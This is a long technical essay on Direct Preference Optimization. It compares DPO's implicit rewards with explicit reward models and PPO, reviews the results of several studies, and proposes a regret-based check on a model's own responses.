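Accuracy has the same problems for an implicit reward as for an explicit one. It ignores the size of reward differences, and it depends on which pairs are in the test. Malik and colleagues' warning about using a reward model and a policy from different model families matters less, because an implicit reward always comes from the same model as its policy. But benchmarks mostly test the implicit reward on other models' responses.

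Accuracy matters most directly when the implicit reward is used to choose among finished responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. In the ten-point example, the policy generates a correct cycle only once in about 1,200 attempts, but sampling 5,000 attempts and keeping the one with the highest implicit reward yields a correct cycle 98% of the time. The policy that Razin and colleagues actually trained produced no correct cycles, so there were none to choose using its implicit reward.

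## Do DPO policies lose to policies trained with an explicit reward model?

If the implicit reward's lower accuracy makes policies worse, DPO policies should lose to policies trained by RLHF. They usually do, by margins ranging from less than one point to more than twenty. But RLHF both uses an explicit reward model to score responses and trains the policy on responses it has just written instead of stored ones. Either difference could produce a better policy, so the interpretation of each result depends heavily on the comparison's design.

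### Early comparisons with PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with both DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. They also tried iterative DPO, which repeatedly trains the policy on its own samples, labelled by a learned reward model. This narrowed PPO's lead to 36% against 28%.

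On SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers with safety labels, DPO's results depended heavily on the data.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness score | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs that were both safe or both unsafe | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |

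Better-matched and cleaner data raised DPO's safety rate by 40 points without changing how the implicit reward works, so most of the safety gap had another cause. Iterative DPO became as safe as PPO but stayed much less helpful. Its labels came from a learned reward model, so poor labelling by the implicit reward can't explain the helpfulness gap either.

The widest gap was in competitive programming. After training Code Llama 34B on CodeContests, Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the fine-tuned starting model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases, so this result isn't evidence about how well a learned explicit reward generalises. The DPO model was trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, but it wrote meaningless code. The DPO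 loss lets a policy drift towards responses its training data doesn't cover, and that seems to have happened here.

PPO needed careful tuning to outperform DPO. On introductory problems from another programming benchmark, APPS, a basic PPO run cut the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO. Three changes, including much larger batches and a reference model that slowly followed the policy, raised PPO's rate to 44.4%. With the reference model changing, PPO was no longer maximising the fixed-reference objective, so its higher score doesn't establish lower regret.

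*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) found a much smaller difference. It compared the two methods by training Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on five preference datasets, using the same pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. It led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO training had made the model much less safe. The choice of dataset affected DPO's average more than the switch to PPO did, with scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

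A further experiment suggests that the accuracy gap didn't cause PPO's lead. Ivison and colleagues trained a second reward model on a broader mixture of data, which raised its *RewardBench* score from 61.0 to 79.8. The PPO policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 with the weaker reward model. If gaining almost 19 points didn't help, being three points behind probably wouldn't do much harm. This evidence is only suggestive, because benchmark accuracy isn't accuracy on the policy's own responses. They suggest that the reasoning results arose instead because PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering.

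### Why the two methods might be expected to tie

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) first proves that RLHF and DPO should give the same policy when the reward model class contains exactly the reward functions that the policy class can express as implicit rewards.

DPO and RLHF both fit a reward to the same preference pairs by maximum likelihood, so if they choose from the same set of rewards, they find the same one. RLHF then uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that is optimal for this reward. But this is the implicit reward of the policy DPO learned, and a policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, so RLHF arrives at the policy that DPO found directly.

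The version with a reference model also assumes that the policy class contains the best unrestricted solutions. Shi and colleagues also find no difference in that case. Neither version requires good coverage or a large dataset. The written proofs assume a single best solution, though Swamy and colleagues note that the argument extends to sets of solutions. That extension matters for DPO because its loss has a huge number of minima on any real dataset. The theorem then shows that the same policies are available to both methods, but not which of them training will produce.

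Information theory supports the same conclusion. A reward model trained on a set of human judgements can't contain more information about human preferences than the judgements do, and neither can the labels it gives to new responses.

### A gap of ten to twelve points

The experiments contradict this expectation. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training so that the choice of optimiser could not affect the result. They trained the offline policy on about 93,000 human preference pairs. For the online version, they trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint and adding one linear layer. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair.

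With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. Training both versions on smaller fractions of the data left the gap about the same. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels, and it did better than a second pass over the original preference pairs.

This design still changes both the responses and the labels. Swamy and colleagues argue that fresh responses can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model's labels for them add no information about raters. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because it only limits what an ideal learner could extract from the pairs. Offline DPO leaves the probabilities of responses missing from its dataset undetermined. Labelled fresh pairs determine some of them, even if the labels are only the reward model's extrapolation from old data.

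One of their controls supports this reading. When they replaced the human pairs with pairs that the starting policy wrote and GPT-4o labelled, offline DPO roughly matched online DPO from the same starting policy. They call this unsurprising, since the online version relabels the same kind of text, but it suggests that much of the original gap depended on where the responses in the pairs came from. A further online round starting from the DPO policy, again using responses from the current policy, still helped.

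Almost tripling the number of posts used for online training barely raised the win rate, so the benefit of online training doesn't seem to come from the number of extra samples. A stronger KL penalty doesn't seem to fully explain it either, because adding one to DPO, as HyPO does, only partly closes the gap to online methods.

The explicit reward model also had the highest likelihood on held-out human preference pairs, followed by an implicit reward without a reference model, and then DPO's ordinary implicit reward. The three ranked in the same order when used to select summaries by best-of-n sampling. These results agree with the accuracy gap that Lin and colleagues measured, but they don't show how much of the difference between the policies is due to that gap.

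### Are rewards easier to learn than policies?

Swamy and colleagues favour the hypothesis that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model quickly finds a simple rule that fits the pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rules. Offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the pairs equally well but aren't optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would match RLHF if one could restrict it to the smaller set, provided that the model can represent the policies involved. Nobody knows how to impose that restriction directly, and on this view two-stage RLHF is useful because it does so automatically.

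Reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as full-sized ones, so judging summaries does seem to be simple.

They then tried to remove the difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one. When the task was to summarise a post in two words, online DPO's advantage fell to about one point at most. In the other test, where the reward was ROUGE-L, online training brought no improvement. ROUGE-L measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears, in order, in the model's summary. A judge would have to know each reference summary, and a model that knew them could copy them out, so judging would be no easier than writing.

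Both results fit the hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so stored pairs cover more of what the policy might write, and better coverage alone should narrow the gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs already came from the starting policy. The learned reward model also had to predict the overlap with a text that wasn't in its input, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't be expected to help. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will disappear with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this and suggest that the dataset was far too small.

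The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment of Razin and colleagues removes some of the support for the hypothesis. Swamy and colleagues had attributed the implicit reward's lower held-out likelihood to the difficulty of writing responses, but the experiment showed that an implicit reward can score responses accurately even if its policy hasn't learned to write correct ones. The implicit reward's reliance on particular tokens could instead explain the lower likelihood.

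The hypothesis could still be right about policies. If writing is harder than judging, we would expect a model to judge well and write badly. The policy gap and the accuracy gap would then have different causes, so closing the accuracy gap would not necessarily close the policy gap.

### The same judge, with fresher responses

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on user prompts. They scored responses with the same existing reward model in every run, but varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the responses. This separates the effect of the responses from the effect of the reward model. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to a prompt and reinforces those above the group's average.

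On maths problems, a program that checks the final answer replaced the reward model. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4, and accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems.

| Training | Generating model updated | Win rate (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 81.6 | 57.2 |
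| Online DPO | every step | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | every step | 75.2 | 58.1 |

Offline DPO trailed GRPO by 22 points on chat, but online DPO, which applies the same loss to fresh responses, beat GRPO on chat and roughly matched it on maths. Both versions of DPO used the same judge, so label quality can't explain the 30-point gap between them. On maths, updating the generating model only every 100 steps was enough to reach 58.9%.

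New pairs can correct the implicit reward on responses that the stored pairs didn't cover. They also add the reward model's labels for text that the starting model would seldom have written, so the online runs had more outside information. The offline pairs in this experiment came from the starting model itself, which suggests that new responses have to be sampled from the policy as it changes.

Fresh responses are expensive when each one involves a long series of searches. *OffSeeker* (2026) therefore uses offline DPO instead of online reinforcement learning to train AI agents to do research. The model attempts each task several times, and *OffSeeker* pairs the two best attempts with the two worst, which gives about 21,000 pairs for training.

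### The same procedure, with a different judge

Lin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the accuracy gap affects policies. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on UltraFeedback, both from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B. They then trained the DPO policy for two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts, labelling the new responses with the explicit reward model in one arm and the policy's implicit reward in the other. They measured performance by length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

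| Labels from | Before DPO | First DPO policy | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The explicit reward model's labels added 3.8 points over two rounds, while the implicit reward's labels added 1.0. Both arms trained on the policy's own responses, so fresh data can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the implicit reward was the worse labeller, although it comes from one small model, and Lin and colleagues give no error bars for these results.

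Both arms used the same first DPO policy, with a win rate of 10.09%, and the experiment never compared it with an RLHF policy trained on the same pairs, so the result isn't evidence that the first policy was poor. When a reward labels data for a later policy, its errors enter that policy's training set. The explicit reward model's advantage on new prompts makes those labels more accurate, but they can't affect the first policy, which was already fixed.

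Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also conclude that the explicit model is a key factor, alongside fresh responses. They trained a "golden" reward model from Mistral 7B, used it to relabel HH-RLHF, and later used it to judge the policies. With Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO. The explicit model judged generated responses more accurately than the implicit reward did, and its preference probabilities were closer to the true ones. The probability comparison should be treated with some caution, because their formula for the implicit probabilities omits $\beta$. If their calculation also omitted it, the implicit reward would look much more overconfident than it was.

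Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O, keeps the stored responses and trains the policy to match both the recorded choices and the explicit reward model's estimated probabilities. It performs about as well as iterative DPO and takes about 42% less training time. That suggests a developer can get much of the benefit of an explicit model without generating new responses. But the gain may not come from better generalisation. Training on probabilities such as 80% also prevents the runaway margins that one-sided labels cause, and Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the theoretical advantage to less noisy labels.

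### When the implicit reward helps as a labeller

Labelling with the implicit reward has produced much larger gains elsewhere. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DICE, a method in which a DPO-trained model writes 16 responses to each prompt. The responses with the highest and lowest implicit reward, after a penalty for length, form a new preference pair. Each round trains on equal parts new pairs and original preference data. Two rounds raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr 7B, and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 8B model. Two further rounds of DPO on the original data alone lowered Zephyr's win rate to 5.0% and raised Llama's only to 21.0%.

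How much of this comes from the implicit reward? If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and training is perfect, the closed-form solution gives a simple answer. In each round DICE uses the previous policy as the new reference model. Starting from a DPO policy $\pi_0$ with implicit reward $\hat r_0$, the first round should therefore produce

$$\pi_1 \;\propto\; \pi_0\,\exp(\hat r_0/\beta) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp(2\hat r_0/\beta).$$

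This policy is optimal for the old implicit reward with $\beta$ cut in half. Without the length penalty and the old data, relabelling would add no information about what people prefer and would only weaken the KL penalty. That can help if the original $\beta$ was too large, but it amplifies the whole implicit reward, including its errors.

The results for Zephyr after one round fit this analysis fairly well.

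| Training data | No length penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs only | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| Half new, half original | 15.9% | 19.0% |

On its own, the implicit reward raised the win rate by 0.6 points, about as much as another round of training on the old data. That is close to the 0.9 points Lin and colleagues found in their first round. Most of DICE's improvement depended on a length penalty, which corrected a bias towards longer responses. Without it, the responses labelled as better were on average 1,031 characters longer than those labelled as worse. A similar correction might have narrowed the gap between the two arms of the Gemma experiment, though nobody has tested this.

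Chen, Liu and colleagues also report a case in which the implicit reward was more accurate than explicit reward models. On 500 pairs written by Zephyr, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. This reverses the usual accuracy gap, on the kind of text that matters most for the policy. However, the pairs came from DICE's own training set. DICE had selected them because its length-adjusted implicit reward rated one response far above the other, and a reward model tends to look more accurate on the pairs it is most confident about. No policy was trained on the explicit model's labels, so the comparison covers only accuracy. DICE stopped improving after three rounds.

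## How much confidence does a DPO-trained model deserve?

A developer can use a DPO-trained model to write responses or to score them with its implicit reward, and evidence about one use is often weak evidence about the other. The relevance of a measurement also depends on which prompts it covered and who or what wrote the responses.

### What each measurement supports

| Measurement | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
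|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy on training pairs | Training fitted the direction of the recorded preferences | New prompts and new responses |
| Reward accuracy on held-out pairs | The implicit reward ranks similar pairs from the same source | The size of reward differences; responses unlike those in the dataset |
| Reward accuracy under distribution shift | The implicit reward can rank unfamiliar text of the kind tested | Whether the policy itself writes good responses |
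| Reward accuracy on the model's own responses | The implicit reward correctly orders the text that users will see | The size of its errors; good responses that the policy rarely writes |
| Win rate | A judge prefers the model's responses to a baseline's on the tested prompts | Regret, which includes the KL penalty; faults that the judge overlooks |
| Direct safety tests | The model behaves acceptably on the tested prompts | Other prompts, including those an attacker might devise |

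Some bad results matter more than others. Low accuracy may come from pairs of responses that are nearly equal in quality, where mistakes add little regret. But a failed safety test is a fault in the output, whatever the accuracy. The last two rows therefore matter most for a model that will only be used to generate text.

Even a perfect score on a safety test gives limited assurance. If a model correctly refuses 1,000 unsafe requests drawn at random from some source, its failure rate on that source is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. At a million such requests a day, the model could still fail on up to 3,000 of them. The bound also doesn't cover users who keep rewording a request until one version works.

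A good score on one measure can also hide worse performance on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a penalty on length. With the strongest penalty, responses averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without it, and multiple-choice accuracy did not change. The penalty looked successful on those two measures, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model expressed slightly more confidence in its answers.

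They also prove that an evaluator can tell a successful fix from a harmful one by comparing the optimised policies' own responses before and after the change. The evaluator needs the true reward of those responses and a measure of every unwanted feature that might increase. They surveyed 30 published studies of bias fixes, and none reported all the evidence required. The theorem covers DPO as well as RLHF, but in practice nobody has the true reward, and a list of unwanted features may be incomplete.

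### How to read low accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin and colleagues conclude from their accuracy gap that reinforcement learning may have benefits over DPO. As evidence about the DPO policy itself, the gap supports only two warnings.

When DPO's implicit reward is reused to filter data, label new pairs or choose among another model's responses, its ranking mistakes directly affect the result, as in Lin and colleagues' iterative DPO experiment.

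The other warning concerns untested prompts. If the implicit reward ranks responses to legal questions badly, some of the policy's probabilities are wrong too. The errors may be confined to responses the policy would never write, or they may also affect the ones it does write. Judging the policy's own answers to legal questions would show which is the case.

The implicit reward's accuracy under distribution shift can't replace that test. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and a benchmark contains a million responses, each with probability $e^{-50}$ under the policy. If the implicit reward is 1 too low for half of them and 1 too high for the rest, its accuracy on the benchmark could be zero. Yet by the regret formula, the errors on these responses add less than $10^{-12}$ to the regret. They matter only as evidence of a wider pattern of errors, which may or may not extend to the policy's usual responses.

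The evidence for these warnings is also limited. Lin and colleagues worked with English data, mainly on chat, summarisation and instruction-following, and left code generation and reasoning to future work.

### Small changes that should not matter

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model's judgements hold when the text changes in realistic ways. It applies ten kinds of change to ordinary preference pairs. Five affect the prompt: added quotation marks, odd spacing around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link, and typing errors. Five affect the responses: synonyms, greater length, structured formatting, translation, and translation combined with formatting.

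For each pair, they compute the reward model's confidence in the preferred response, $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, before and after the change. The effect size is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the changes across pairs. To test whether the fall could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the individual changes many times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. This method can detect a loss of confidence even when the ranking stays the same.

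In a test of 26 reward models on *RM-Bench*, 21 were reported to fail on the chat pairs, although the results table marks at least one significant drop for 22. The models had the most trouble with synonyms and translation. Most were explicit reward models, so this weakness is not limited to implicit rewards.

Two of the models, Tulu 2 DPO 13B and SOLAR 10.7B Instruct, were trained with DPO. The table shows how many of the ten changes significantly lowered each model's confidence, with the largest significant effect size in brackets.

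| Test pairs | Tulu 2 DPO | SOLAR |
|---|---|---|
| *RM-Bench*, chat | 0 | 5 (0.91) |
| *RM-Bench*, maths | 0 | 0 |
| *RM-Bench*, code | 0 | 0 |
| *RM-Bench*, safety: should answer | 2 (0.24) | 4 (0.42) |
| *RM-Bench*, safety: should refuse | 4 (0.61) | 0 |
| *RewardBench*, chat | 6 (0.33) | 3 (0.31) |

Tulu looked entirely stable on one set of chat pairs and unstable on another, so passing one test is weak evidence of general stability. The two models also failed in different cases. On requests that a model should refuse, Tulu's confidence fell when the responses became longer or changed language, while SOLAR's did not fall significantly.

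Both models date from 2023, and two models can't represent DPO models in general. SOLAR's sensitivity to length and formatting might also be partly due to how Zang and colleagues computed its reward. When a DPO model's reference model is unavailable, they use the policy's log-probability alone, which depends strongly on length. They don't say whether they did this for SOLAR.

Some of the changes may also have made responses worse. In one of the paper's own examples, the original response correctly works out that the 23rd of a month starting on a Monday is a Tuesday. The lengthened version says Wednesday, so a reward model's confidence in it should fall.

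Zang and colleagues then tested whether unstable rewards lead to worse policies. They chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. With each reward model, they used PPO to train two policies from Llama 3 8B, one on clean text and the other on text with the changes described above. GPT-5 compared the two policies' responses. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and the win rate of the policy trained on altered text was −0.88. The correlation between the change in reward accuracy and that win rate was only −0.26, which was not statistically significant.

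This is good evidence that confidence can reveal problems that accuracy doesn't, though choosing models from the two extremes probably strengthened the correlation. The evidence applies to a DPO model whose implicit reward will be used to train another policy. The experiment didn't test whether an unstable implicit reward comes with a poor DPO policy.

### A check on the model's own responses

A more direct test of the policy, derived from the regret formula, would compare the implicit reward with people's preferences on pairs of responses that the trained model itself wrote. This test is a proposal, not an established method.

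For each of many prompts, sample two responses, $y$ and $y'$, from the trained model. Ask several judges which is better, and let $p$ be the share who choose $y$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of that choice equal the true reward difference, so

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \hat r_\theta(x,y')\big)$$

is the difference between the implicit reward's errors on the two responses. The average of $d^2$ is twice the variance of the error, which gives

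$$\text{regret} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[d^2]}{4\beta}.$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of $d^2$ is 0.18 and the regret is 0.45. At this $\beta$, an error of 0.3 means that the log-probability of the whole response is off by 3.

The judges' votes add noise. With 20 votes on a closely matched pair, the estimated log-odds have a variance of about 0.2, more than the 0.18 the test is meant to measure. Squaring $d$ directly would give an estimated regret of about 0.95. A better method is to split the votes in half, calculate $d$ separately from each half, and average the product of the two results. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average. With 1,000 closely matched pairs, the standard error of the regret estimate would be roughly 0.05. If the judges are nearly unanimous, however, 20 votes are too few to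 distinguish a large reward gap from a very large one, and the estimate is much less reliable.

The regret depends on $\beta$ as much as on the errors. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, used $\beta = 5$ when training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with DPO. With the standard loss, that value would reduce the regret in the example to 0.009. But some versions of DPO divide each response's log-probability by its length. For a 300-token response, $\beta = 5$ would then act like a $\beta$ of about 0.017, and the same errors would give a regret of 2.7. Since the effective $\beta$ would vary with length, the regret formula would no longer hold exactly. An evaluator therefore needs the developer's exact loss and the right reference model.

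Judges can share the policy's mistakes. If a language model that favours long answers both labelled the training pairs and judges the test pairs, its bias will appear in both the log-odds and the implicit rewards. The two will agree, so the measured error will be small even if users prefer shorter answers. Independent human judges would reduce this risk.

The test also relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which we can partly check by comparing three responses in pairs. If the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C don't sum to the log-odds of preferring A to C, $d$ partly measures the failure of that assumption.

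The most serious limit is rare responses. In the Gaussian example, half of the optimal policy's responses would come from a group that the trained model produces about once in 740 attempts. A modest sample contains few of them, so the regret estimate of 0.45 depends on assuming that the errors remain Gaussian in the tail. If every error were instead +0.3 or −0.3, with equal probability, the standard deviation would be the same but the regret would be only 0.23.

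The test can also miss a problem completely. Suppose the implicit reward is exact except for one excellent response, which it scores 1 too low. The trained model writes that response once in 10,000 attempts. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would write it 69% of the time, and the regret is 0.12. A sample of 1,000 responses would have a 90% chance of missing it, and the estimated regret would then be close to zero. Comparing the model's responses with strong ones from people or other models could expose some of these cases.

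If the judges are sound, a large estimated regret would be a good reason to doubt the policy. A small one would mean that the implicit reward is accurate on the responses the model usually writes, which reward accuracy can't establish. There could still be better responses that the model almost never writes.

### Where DPO comes in the training of released models

All these measurements apply to the model an evaluator tests, which may not be the model a developer releases. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 models follow the recipe of Tülu 3, an earlier set of open models. The recipe is supervised fine-tuning, then DPO with on-policy preference data, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from checking answers automatically.

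In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) use the same order of training stages for their next models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the last stage rewards correct maths answers, working code and following precise instructions, and a language model scores general chat.

In the DPO data for that version, Qwen 3 32B wrote the preferred response to each prompt and the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, with no judgement of individual responses. The implicit reward therefore learns what distinguishes a strong model's answers from a weak model's, which need not match what people prefer. Every label also favours the larger model, so the loss keeps rewarding wider margins. Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping early was important, and they tuned the number of pairs.

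Further supervised fine-tuning on answers from Qwen 3 32B made the model worse, but DPO on the pairs, which contrasted such answers with poor ones, still improved it on many benchmarks. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage. The last two columns are the released versions, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which had 750 and 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning respectively.

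| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points, but the whole gain had disappeared by the end of the longer reinforcement learning run. DPO barely changed the safety score, which rose 18 points afterwards. Someone who tested the DPO version would have overestimated the final model's chat score and underestimated its safety score.

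The implicit reward from the DPO stage has the same problem. Let $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ be the policy after DPO and $\pi_{\text{final}}$ the released one. By the definition of the implicit reward,

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \hat r_{\text{DPO}} + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}.$$

The left-hand side is the released model's own implicit reward, measured relative to the original reference model. It equals the DPO stage's implicit reward plus the change from reinforcement learning. A KL penalty would have limited that change, but Ettinger and colleagues left it out to allow larger updates. A perfect implicit reward after DPO would therefore not make the released model optimal, and if that reward were poor, the released model could still be much better than the DPO model. The last stage also did not optimise the KL-regularised objective that defines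 regret.

Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains when it started from the DPO model than when it followed supervised fine-tuning directly. Part of DPO's value in their recipe is therefore that it gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, which reward accuracy doesn't measure.

Not every developer uses all three stages. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the open model SmolLM was trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning. Two other open reasoning models, OpenThinker3 and S1, had only supervised fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects the behaviour of models trained on it, follows the Olmo 3 recipe but stops after DPO on about 150,000 pairs. When DPO is the last stage, its implicit reward belongs to the finished model, and the check on the model's own responses applies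 directly.
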